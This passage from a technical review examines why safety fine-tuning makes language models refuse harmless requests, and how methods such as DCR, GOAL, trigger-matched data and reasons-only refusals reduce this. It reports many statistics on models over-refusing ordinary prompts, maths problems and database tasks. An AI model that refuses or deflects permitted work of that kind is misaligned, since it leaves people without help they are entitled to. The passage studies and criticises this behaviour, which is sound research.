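Most requests in a real dataset appear only once, so a refusal matters mainly through its effect on other requests. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, illustrate this kind of effect with handwritten digits. When a network takes a training step on a picture of a 4, it also becomes more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two look similar. Its labels for digits that look different barely change.

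They express this as a formula. After one training step on a request *x* with target *y*, the model's log-probabilities on another request *x*′ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_t(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}^t(x')\;\mathcal{K}^t(x',x)\;\mathcal{G}^t(x,y)$$

Here η is the step size. The last factor, 𝒢, is the slope of the loss with respect to each token's raw score. Combined with the minus sign at the front, it pushes the target token up and the rest down.

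The middle factor, 𝒦, determines how much a training step on *x* carries over to the raw scores for *x*′. Every raw score has a gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. 𝒦 multiplies the gradients for *x*′ by those for *x*. The product is large if the same weights affect both requests in the same way, and near zero if the requests depend on different weights. The remaining factor, 𝒜, converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability, since one token's probability can rise only if others fall.

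A simplified example shows how strongly the outcome depends on similarity. Suppose a model can only open with "Sorry" or "Sure", and has a 2% chance of refusing any request before training. Training on refusals of a harmful request then increases the log-odds of refusing it by 6, which raises the probability to 89%. If another request has 80% of the similarity that the harmful request has to itself, its log-odds rise by 4.8 and the model refuses it 71% of the time. At 50% the model refuses 29% of the time, and at 20% it refuses 6% of the time.

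Training on answers also spreads to other requests, making refusals less likely. The total change on *x*′ is a sum over all the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to *x*′. When all the requests are identical, the weights are equal and the sum is zero at *q* = *r*, as before. A pseudo-harmful prompt may be close to many of the refused requests and far from most of the answered ones, and the refusals then have more influence on it than their number alone would give them. Two requests can be similar to a model merely because they share harmless wording, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) treats as a cause of false refusals.

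The framework also fits the 2024 penalty experiments. Ren and Sutherland prove that when training lowers the probability of one of a simple classifier's outputs, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other output was already most likely. When the penalised output is a harmful reply, the most likely alternative may be an apology.

### Measuring the similarity

The formula predicts false refusals only if harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts are similar in this sense. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu and colleagues measured this similarity after repeating the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* recipe. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts from a public preference dataset, with refusals written by GPT-4o. The two larger models then replied safely to 95% and 93% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest to 72%. The smallest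 model also refused 27% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 34% and Llama-3-8B refused 21%.

During training, Lu and colleagues also tracked the total probability that a model gave to a fixed list of refusal phrases. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages on the request "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms." The model gave no visible refusal because they used greedy decoding, but it might have refused if they had used sampling.

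That figure comes from the hurricane prompt alone, on the smallest model. Averages over 300 ordinary Alpaca requests also rose sharply on that model, but on the two larger models the probability for the hurricane prompt barely changed. The measure may also be too high, because the list contains overlapping phrases such as "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", and adding their probabilities counts some replies twice.

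Computing 𝒦 in full is impossible for a model with billions of weights, so Lu and colleagues approximated it using the most likely first tokens and a subset of the weights. They compared 25 harmful, 25 pseudo-harmful and 25 ordinary prompts. Harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts were highly similar at the start of safety training, and their similarity stayed roughly constant throughout. Standard SFT therefore teaches the model to refuse but not to distinguish between the two kinds of prompt. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which builds on Ren and Sutherland's framework, also describes the similarity between examples as fairly stable during training.

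Lu and colleagues report only the magnitude of 𝒦, so a large value shows that training on one prompt changes the model's predictions on the other, but not that it makes refusal more likely. They also found that pseudo-harmful prompts were more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another. Training on answers to ordinary requests should therefore affect pseudo-harmful prompts too, and the similarity scores alone don't show whether those answers or the refusals have the stronger effect.

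### Separating the prompts before safety training

If standard SFT leaves the similarity unchanged, one remedy is to reduce it beforehand. Lu and colleagues' method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds a short stage before ordinary safety training. This stage uses 500 harmful prompts and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest, and its main objective requires no replies. It compares the activations of pairs of prompts at a middle layer of the model by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity between two prompts of the same kind until it reaches 0.75, and lowers the similarity between a harmful and a pseudo-harmful prompt until it falls to 0.25. The layers above the middle layer stay frozen.

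DCR changes activations, but refusals spread through gradients. Lu and colleagues offer a proof that making activations less similar also makes gradients less similar, but one step uses an inequality in the wrong direction. Their measurement is better evidence. After the contrastive stage, the gradient similarity between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts had fallen substantially.

The method also reduced false refusals. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model answered, in three collections that DCR did not train on, and the share of harmful prompts to which it replied safely:

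| Model | Training | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 72% | 75% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DCR first | 83% | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34% | 87% | 80% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DCR first | 71% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 59% | 89% | 85% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | DCR first | 85% | 92% | 90% | 91% |

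Lu and colleagues also added the XSTest prompts to the ordinary safety training. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on OR-Bench from 34% to 53% but did not raise the other two models' compliance on that benchmark. The same prompts helped more when used in the contrastive stage.

The extra stage takes less than a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for the safety training. The larger drawback is that it weakens other abilities. Llama-3-8B fell from 56% to 51% on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and from 45% to 39% on another science test. When a language model compared replies from the two larger models, it chose the DCR versions over the standard versions only 46% of the time. Running the stage for five passes over the data instead of three lowered this rate for the smallest model from 52% to 44%. So the stage has to separate prompts enough for the model to tell them apart, but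 not so much that the model loses other things stored in the same layers.

### Refusal gradients point the same way

Similarity between pairs of prompts only partly explains how refusals spread, because what a model learns depends on the combined effect of thousands of training steps. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of individual training examples. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients for refusing harmful requests were very similar to one another, while those for answering ordinary requests varied widely.

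All refusals sound alike, so the resemblance could simply reflect their wording. To check, Chen and colleagues took 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests and paired both with the same 200 refusals. They then paired the harmless requests with helpful answers as well. For each group, they found the ten directions that captured most of the gradients and calculated how much of the total squared length lay along them:

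| Requests | Target replies | Share in ten directions | Share after subtracting the group's average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Harmless | The same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Harmless | Helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

If the 200 gradients in a group had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other, ten directions would hold 5%. Changing the targets of harmless requests from answers to refusals raised the share from 29% to 57%, so the wording of the refusals explains a good part of the concentration. The further rise to 78% comes from the harmful requests.

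Gradients that point the same way reinforce each other, while scattered ones largely cancel. In the extreme case, 1,000 identical refusal gradients of length 1 add up to a length of 1,000, while 20,000 answer gradients of the same length, all at right angles to one another, add up to only 141. Real gradients lie between these extremes. An average cosine similarity of just 0.01 among the answer gradients would raise their total to about 2,000. The comparison therefore shows how a minority of refusals could have a large effect, but it does not measure that effect in practice.

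### When refusing one request favours refusing another

Chen and colleagues then worked out when a step towards refusing harmful requests also favours refusing a harmless one. For a pseudo-harmful prompt *x*, they define the model's preference for refusing as

$$m(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x) - \log p_\theta(\text{answer}\mid x)$$

Let **g**_ref be the gradient of the loss for refusing *x*, **g**_ans the gradient for answering it, and **ḡ** the average gradient for refusing harmful requests. A training step on the harmful requests changes the weights by −η**ḡ**. For a small step, the preference changes by

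$$m(\theta-\eta\bar{\mathbf g}) - m(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle \mathbf g_{\text{ref}} - \mathbf g_{\text{ans}},\ \bar{\mathbf g}\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point broadly the same way. The model moves towards refusing *x* if the harmful requests' gradient has a larger inner product with the gradient for refusing *x* than with the gradient for answering it. The sign of this quantity shows which way the prediction moves, which the size of 𝒦 does not.

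Their Proposition 1 splits the inner product into a part *A*, which lies within the ten refusal directions, and a part *R*, which lies outside them. If *A* is larger than the absolute value of *R*, a small enough training step must increase the preference for refusing. This follows from a standard first-order approximation and would hold for any model. Chen and colleagues used 200 pseudo-harmful prompts, kept out of training, to test whether real models meet the condition.

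The condition held for between 70% and 84% of the prompts, across three chat models and all five passes through the training data. The proposition makes no prediction for the remaining prompts, because the preference can also rise when the condition fails. Chen and colleagues then took actual training steps and compared the predicted changes with the observed ones. The rank correlation was between 0.24 and 0.37, so the formula is a weak guide to which prompts show the largest changes in preference. They accept that shared gradients may not be the only cause of false refusals.

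### Projecting out the refusal directions

Chen and colleagues tried giving refusals less weight when training Llama-2-7B-Chat. Halving the weight raised compliance on OKTest from 92% to 97%, but lowered safe replies on JailbreakBench from 96% to 86%.

Their own method, GOAL, leaves the refusals at full strength and edits the gradients of other examples. It trains on 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with answers and 100 pseudo-harmful prompts with answers. Before each update, it removes from the gradient **g** of every pseudo-harmful example the part that lies in the ten refusal directions:

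$$\tilde{\mathbf g} = \mathbf g - \mathbf P\mathbf g$$

The matrix **P** picks out that part. GOAL also adds a contrastive loss like DCR's, applied at the final layer, and trains only a block of middle layers.

This remedy is less direct than Proposition 1 might suggest. The method changes only what the model learns from the helpful answers. It leaves the gradients of the harmful examples unchanged, so those examples still make the model more likely to refuse pseudo-harmful prompts. One might even expect the method to backfire, because a helpful answer could counteract refusal most strongly along the refusal directions.

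Chen and colleagues show that the projection lowers the preference for refusing, compared with leaving the gradient alone, when

$$\langle \mathbf P\mathbf g_{\text{ref}},\ \mathbf P\mathbf g_{\text{ans}}\rangle > \lVert \mathbf P\mathbf g_{\text{ans}}\rVert^2$$

This happens if, within the refusal directions, the gradients for refusing and answering point roughly the same way and the refusal gradient is longer. Training on the answer would then raise the probability of the refusal more than that of the answer, at least along those directions. The condition held for 70% to 76% of the prompts.

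Most of the improvement comes from the answered pseudo-harmful prompts, with or without the projection. Ordinary SFT on the same 500 examples achieved between 83% and 92% of the total drop in the average preference for refusing, and the projection added the rest. The table shows the share of prompts answered on OKTest, which supplied none of the training prompts:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | DCR | Projection only | GOAL |
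|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 64% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 76% | 92% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 72% | 94% | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 97% | 97% | not reported | 99% |

On the harder part of OR-Bench, which did supply training prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 26% before training, 66% after ordinary SFT and 77% after GOAL. The newest model, Qwen3-8B, had little room to improve and rose from 84% to 86% with either method.

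The choice of directions matters. When Chen and colleagues projected out ten random directions instead, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered fewer pseudo-harmful prompts than it did after ordinary SFT, and it answered fewer still when they removed the main directions of the harmless examples. The extra answers under GOAL also seem useful. Three human raters compared Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to 200 pseudo-harmful prompts. They judged 10% of the GOAL replies to be needless refusals, compared with 21.5% after ordinary SFT, and 76% to be useful, compared with 66.5%.

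GOAL kept safety close to the level of ordinary SFT, and in the main tests no general benchmark score fell more than 0.7 percentage points below the original model's. Finding the refusal directions added about two minutes to a run of nine and a half minutes. But the method needs a separate gradient for every training example, and Chen and colleagues used only 500 examples. Nobody has shown that it works on a dataset the size of Olmo 3's.

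DCR did less well in these tests than in its own paper. Compared with ordinary SFT on Gemma-7B-it, it answered more OKTest prompts but fewer XSTest prompts, and its safety score on JailbreakBench was 89% rather than 96%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DCR's developers designed it for base models, while Chen and colleagues applied it to chat models that had already learned to refuse. Separating the prompts at that stage may be too late.

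Both methods also assume that false refusals resemble refusals of harmful requests closely enough for the same treatment to work on both. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied false refusals in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment. They compared activations, not gradients, and found that refusals of harmful requests shared one direction across tasks, while the direction for false refusals changed from task to task. The false-refusal directions overlapped only partly with the harmful one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.41, and false refusals took more dimensions to describe. If gradients follow the same pattern, ten directions taken from direct harmful requests would miss some of what makes a model refuse to translate a sentence about chlorine gas.

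## Which wording leads models to refuse harmless requests

Similar gradients explain how a refusal can spread from one request to another, but not which words make the two requests similar. Researchers have looked for those words in harmful requests and in the refusals themselves. Harmful requests contain a lot of innocent wording, which a model may learn to associate with refusing. Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, and changing those phrases also changes how many harmless requests a model refuses.

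### The harmless parts of harmful requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful request once the signs of harmful intent are removed. It gives the example of a user asking for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as satisfied customers. Making a video, endorsing a product and the words "Can you help me" are all harmless, but a model trained to refuse this request may learn to refuse in response to any of them.

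The researchers extracted triggers with GPT-4o, which listed the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrote the request to keep those events and remove the harm. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten version, they repeated the extraction with a different random seed. For example, one training request was for a way to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. Its trigger was a request for a way to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely.

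GPT-4o also paraphrased each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changes the words but keeps every object and action. Level 2 may drop one element, which in the filing-cabinet example is the word "legally". Level 3 may drop anything, and in the same example it drops the cabinet, leaving only a request about safely obtaining documents from an office.

The researchers then trained two models to refuse the original harmful requests. One was an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, which a third party had altered to refuse as little as possible. The other was Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which they used a recipe from Qi and colleagues in which the target reply begins to comply and then refuses. Refusals had a weight of 0.2 in the loss and answers to harmless requests had 0.8. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused:

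| Version of the request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Level 1 changes only the phrasing, and it lowers the refusal rate after training by less than one percentage point. Triggers therefore seem to work more like topics than like fixed strings of words. Refusals become clearly rarer only when objects and actions are removed, and even at Level 3 the trained Llama 3 refuses almost half of the requests.

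The researchers also tested whether triggers influence how the model responds to requests not derived from the training data. For each request in Koala, a set of general user requests, they compared its activations with those of its 5 to 20 most similar triggers. The requests that Llama 2 refused were closer to their triggers than the ones it answered. For this test they had trained the model on refusals alone, which makes refusals far more common than they would be in practice.

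### Harmless examples that match the triggers

If training ties refusal to a request's harmless content, answering other requests with the same content should loosen the tie. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this by using 248 answered triggers as the harmless half of the training data. For comparison, it used about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. The first five rows below give the share of harmless requests refused, and the last two give the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse:

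| Test set | Llama 3, before | With Alpaca | With triggers | Qwen2.5, before | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 3.3% | 43.3% | 15.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 0.0% | 95.75% | 0.99% | 0.0% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| SQL-1K (database tasks) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.8% |
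| OR-Bench, hard part | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 10.4% | 99.6% | 51.6% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 90.7% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful) | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 3.6% |

After training with Alpaca, Llama 3 refused nearly every school mathematics problem. With the triggers it refused about one in a hundred, but harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8%. In the paper's table, nine of the ten refusal rates for harmless requests are higher with the triggers than before training, and the tenth, Qwen's rate on mathematics, is unchanged. This contradicts the paper's statement that the triggers bring refusal rates below those of the original models. Both models still refuse at least half of the requests that look most dangerous.

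The maths result doesn't fit the explanation well. A word problem about apples has very little in common with a request to rob a filing cabinet, yet Llama 3 refused maths problems more often than it refused the triggers in the earlier test. The paper suggests that technical words such as "inject" and "execute" sound dangerous, which might explain the refusals of database tasks but hardly those of maths problems. When reinforcement learning replaced SFT, the Llama 3 model trained with Alpaca refused no maths problems.

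Some of the damage may come from the training settings. The paper doesn't state the weight of refusals in the main comparison. Its loss formula sums the losses within each set before weighting them. If refusals had a weight of 0.2 and numbered 256, as in Qi and colleagues' data, they would contribute only 0.3% of the total weight alongside 22,000 Alpaca examples. A collapse into refusal would then be very surprising. Qi and colleagues instead average the loss within each set, which gives refusals 20% of the weight regardless of the number of harmless examples.

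A 20% weight doesn't always cause the collapse. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat at that weight with harmless requests from Alpaca, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, the same model trained with Alpaca refused a third of the Koala requests. Qi and colleagues had the original model write the answers to the Alpaca requests, so training on them reinforced what it already did. Generic harmless data may therefore work much better than the table suggests if the answers come from the model itself.

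A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it compares sets of harmless data derived from the same harmful requests. Training Llama 3 on Level 2 paraphrases instead of the triggers raised refusals on Koala from 21% to 55%. Level 3 paraphrases raised them to 60%, about the same as with Alpaca. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% with the triggers to about 4% with either set of paraphrases. Close matching clearly reduces refusals here, but it also makes the model slightly less safe.

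### Counting refusals by keywords

All these rates come from searching replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that can be very inaccurate. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) compared two detectors on the same replies from the language model LLaDA to XSTest's unsafe prompts. Matching the opening words gave a refusal rate of 53.5%, while WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, gave 97.5%. WildGuard also makes mistakes. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.5% of replies to XSTest, and most of the disagreements involved partial answers.

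When keyword matching misses refusals, a model looks more helpful on harmless requests and less safe on harmful ones than it is. The models in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* learned from stock refusals, which keywords catch fairly easily, and a gap between 96% and 1% is too wide for counting errors to explain. But a reply without a refusal phrase isn't necessarily a good answer, and the paper reports how many maths problems the models refused but not how many they solved.

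### Stock refusals and reasons

Kim and Kim kept the harmful requests fixed and changed the wording of the refusals. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data. Before training, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rewrite every safety reply as a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by at least two sentences of reasons. In the source data, 1,922 of 2,163 replies already open with a refusal and then explain it.

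The same model then produced the variants. In some it moved the statement to the middle or end of the reply, and in others it deleted the statement or the reason. It also reworded the reasons on their own. For a request about making counterfeit money, the specific version begins by saying that counterfeiting money is illegal, while the generic version refers only to "this kind of behavior". The table shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model then answered in full:

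| Target replies to harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Statement in the middle | 58% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| Statement at the end | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
| Statement alone | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Reason alone | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Reason alone, generic | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
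| Reason alone, specific | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

Moving the statement from the start of the reply to the middle raises compliance by 8 to 24 points, although the words stay almost the same. This is expected, since the first token largely determines whether a model refuses. Deleting the statement raises compliance more. Adding a reason after the statement doesn't help at this dose, and three of the four models answered fewer safe prompts with the reason than without it.

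Specific reasons did better than generic ones in every model. A likely explanation is that a stock statement fits any harmful request, so the model can learn to produce it in response to anything that sets those requests apart, even a single alarming word. To predict a specific reason, such as one that mentions counterfeiting, the model has to use what the user asked for.

Length could have been a confounder, because the reasons averaged 361 characters and the bare statements 89. To test this, Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, which reduced the average to 98 characters. The models trained on these short reasons answered between 69% and 74% of the safe prompts, far more than those trained on statements of similar length. The pattern also held in larger models. Llama-3.1-70B answered 50% of the prompts after training on both parts and 75% after training on reasons alone.

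The improvement comes with little loss of safety. On the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, compliance rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral when the statement was left out of the training data. Gemma's rate didn't change, and Qwen's rose by one point. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 prompts, so these differences amount to a few replies. With GPT-5.1, which Kim and Kim used as a second judge, the rates after training on reasons alone were only 2% for Llama and 0% for Mistral. Across four tests that include attempts to trick the model, average harmful compliance was slightly lower in all four models after training on reasons alone than after training on both parts.

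The judging rules probably enlarge the gap on harmless prompts. Kim and Kim told their judge to count any reply with an apology or disclaimer as a refusal, even if it later gave the information. One reply began with an apology for having no body to shoot a goal with, then gave advice on shooting. Many users would accept this clumsy reply as an answer. A more lenient judge raised the score of the Llama model trained on reasons alone from 71% to 81%. Kim and Kim don't report lenient scores for the models trained on refusal statements. Those models' replies presumably contain more apologies, so their scores might rise more.

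Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, found a similar effect with a different design. They trained 15 base models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests. They paired the harmful requests with either standard refusals or refusals that followed a short reflection on the request. Llama 2 70B answered 96% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained with reflections written by GPT-4, compared with 64% when trained on standard refusals. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 1% or less on both tests.

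The reflections move the refusal away from the start of the reply and teach the model to describe a sensitive request before deciding how to respond. For "How can I kill a Python process?", the trained Llama 2 7B first noted that the question concerned programming and then answered it. Si and colleagues can't separate the two effects. Kim and Kim tried to get the second effect alone by adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts of their trained models. This made little difference, so a general instruction to reason does not replace a change in the training replies.

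### Why a fixed opening does harm

Kim and Kim argue that stock statements make models rely on superficial cues. Some of their evidence concerns how certain a model is about its first token, which they measured by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. On XSTest's safe prompts, Llama's average entropy was 0.25 after training with statements and 0.84 after training on reasons alone. On ordinary requests the averages were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.76. The reply of the model trained with statements is therefore set early when a request merely looks dangerous. But low entropy is unsurprising in a model whose safety replies all began alike, and it doesn't show which part of the request prompted the opening.

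To find out, they blanked out one token of the request at a time and measured how much the entropy changed. They then sorted the influential tokens by hand for 79 safe XSTest prompts. In the model trained on reasons alone, the influential tokens carried the meaning of the request in 78 cases. In the model trained with statements, they did so in 7, while the model reacted mainly to a risky word in 48 and to a word with little meaning in the other 24. The sorting depends on human judgement, but the difference is very large.

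Another experiment tested whether the harm comes from the words of refusal or from repetition. Kim and Kim put the neutral phrase "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason. In a further version they replaced the fixed refusal with 15 handwritten ones in different styles. The shares of safe XSTest prompts answered were:

| Opening of the safety replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
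|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Fifteen different refusals | 55% | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 44% | 55% | 51% | 54% |
| None | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |

In three of the models, the friendly phrase undid most of the benefit of deleting the refusal. These models seem to have learned to associate the phrase with safety replies, so a model that began with it went on to deflect the request. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one of them thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The model trained on reasons alone suggested epoxy putty and explained how to apply it.

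Varying the refusals helped Llama and Mistral, but Qwen gained only six points and Gemma did not improve. It also made some models less safe. Mistral's compliance with AdvBench requests, for example, rose from 1% to 10%, perhaps because 256 examples are too few to teach 15 ways of refusing. Rewriting stock refusals in varied styles therefore looks like a weaker remedy than removing them from the start of the reply.

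In the most direct test, Kim and Kim linked refusal statements to five words in requests: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each word, they made a training set in which only the replies to requests containing that word, about 51 of the 256, included a refusal statement. The other replies gave only reasons. Kim and Kim then tested each model on 50 harmless requests for each of the five words.

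A few dozen stock refusals attached to requests containing a common word were enough to make models refuse harmless requests with that word more often. Compliance fell for the chosen word in all 20 combinations of word and model. With Mistral, attaching the refusals to "steal" requests cut compliance with harmless "steal" requests from 68% to 40%. The average drop was about 17 percentage points for the chosen word and 6 for the other four. Llama's compliance with "money" requests fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals were attached to a different word, so Kim and Kim's description of the other requests as largely unaffected is too strong.

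The effect also appears without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim gave base models a few example conversations in the prompt and varied the safety replies in the same way. Llama answered 52% of the safe XSTest prompts when the replies contained both statements and reasons, and 81% when they contained only reasons. A base model must therefore already be inclined to copy a stock opening onto requests that resemble the examples.

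### Repetition in real safety data

If fixed openings cause false refusals, the repetitiveness of real safety data matters. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured it as the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs, so a lower share means more repetition. The share was 4.8% for the replies in WildJailbreak, 10.3% for the safety part of the *Tulu 3* data and 15.2% for WildGuardMix, compared with 20.5% for 100,000 other replies from the *Tulu 3* data.

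Safety replies are clearly more repetitive by this measure, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the ordinary replies include more than one language, which adds distinct word pairs. Their most common phrases include Spanish ones such as "sin embargo". The refusals also seem less uniform than the paper suggests. "I'm sorry" occurs 5,062 times in the *Tulu 3* safety replies. If that count covers all 100,000 or more replies, as the paper states, at most about one in twenty contains the phrase.

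Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data and tested it on XSTest. They report that false refusals rose from 63% with no safety data to 74% with 10% safety data, 84% with 40%, and 97% with safety data alone. The 63% figure is hard to believe, since models trained only on answers usually refuse very little.

The paper's numbers may be overall accuracy on XSTest rather than rates of false refusal. The paper calls them the "precision" of rejecting harmless prompts, which is not a standard definition of false refusal, and it follows the testing procedure of *Tulu 3*, which scores XSTest by accuracy on the safe and unsafe prompts together. A model that answers everything would score 56% on that measure, close to the reported starting point. *Tulu 3*'s safety data includes harmless requests paired with answers, and training on these could raise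 the score. If the numbers are accuracies, higher is better, and the table shows models improving as the share of safety data grows, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The paper gives too little detail to tell which reading is right.

Liu and colleagues' explanation concerns the residual stream, the activations that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. They argue that safety data concentrates the variation in these activations along a few directions, and that this causes false refusals. Their remedy adds a term to the training loss:

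$$-\,\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}$$

Each σ_j² measures how much the activations in a batch vary along one direction. The directions are ordered from most to least variation, so the fraction is the share of variation in the top *k* of *d* directions. Because of the minus sign, training that lowers this term concentrates more of the variation in those *k* directions. This matches the section that introduces the term, which says that it encourages concentration, but the abstract describes it as a penalty on concentration.

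With the extra term, the 1B model's XSTest score rose from 0.51 to 0.86, and an 8B model's rose from 0.56 to 0.89 (higher is better). Scores on the safety tests rose too. The method may work, but these results don't support the paper's claim that repetitive refusals cause false refusals by concentrating activations. If training used the printed formula, false refusals fell as the variation became more concentrated, which contradicts that claim.

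## Effects on instruction following and reasoning

A model trained on refusals can do worse on a test in two ways. It can decline problems it could have solved, or it can attempt them and get more of them wrong. Most benchmarks give zero for both. If a model declines a share *D* of the problems and solves a share *C* of those it attempts, its score is

$$S = (1-D)\,C$$

If a model's score falls from 80% to 60% after training, the model may be refusing a quarter of the problems and solving the others as well as before, in which case training has only changed when it refuses. It may instead be attempting every problem and solving fewer, in which case training has damaged an ability or the model's tendency to use it.

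### The Poison of Alignment

Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *The Poison of Alignment*, made the first strong claim that refusals in fine-tuning data lead to worse attempts. Their data came from GoatChat, a chatbot app with over 3 million users, and from Guanaco, a public set of conversations. After removing broken chats and duplicates, they also removed "aligned" answers, by which they meant replies that withhold the information the user asked for. This last filter took out about a third of the data. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B with the same settings on the data before and after the filter:

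| Benchmark | LLaMA 2 7B, not fine-tuned | Trained with refusals | Trained without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

The paper's main result is a relative gain of 4% to 33% from training without refusals. In percentage points, the gains range from 1.4 to 5.5. The 33% gain is on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. The model trained with refusals solved 15 of them and the other model solved 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the MMLU gain because that test has thousands of questions, but each dataset had only one reported training run.

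Even without the refusals, the fine-tuned model scored below the original LLaMA 2 on HumanEval and DROP, so something else in the fine-tuning reduced some of its ability. The filter also cut the amount of fine-tuning by a third. Bekbayev and colleagues mention that more than one pass through the data made their models worse, so removing any third of the data might have helped. Training a model with a random third removed would have tested this, but they didn't do it. Less training wouldn't easily explain the MMLU results, though, where only the model trained without refusals scored clearly above the original.

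The paper doesn't report whether the filter used keywords, a classifier or human readers, and it gives no error rate. A third is a very large share for refusals, since safety examples of every kind make up about 5% of the instruct data for Olmo 3. The filter may have caught many short, evasive or poor answers, in which case the gain came from general cleaning. The paper also doesn't count how often the models declined a benchmark question. HumanEval and DROP require written answers, so some of the improvement on them could come from fewer refusals rather than better attempts.

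### What training on replies alone suggests

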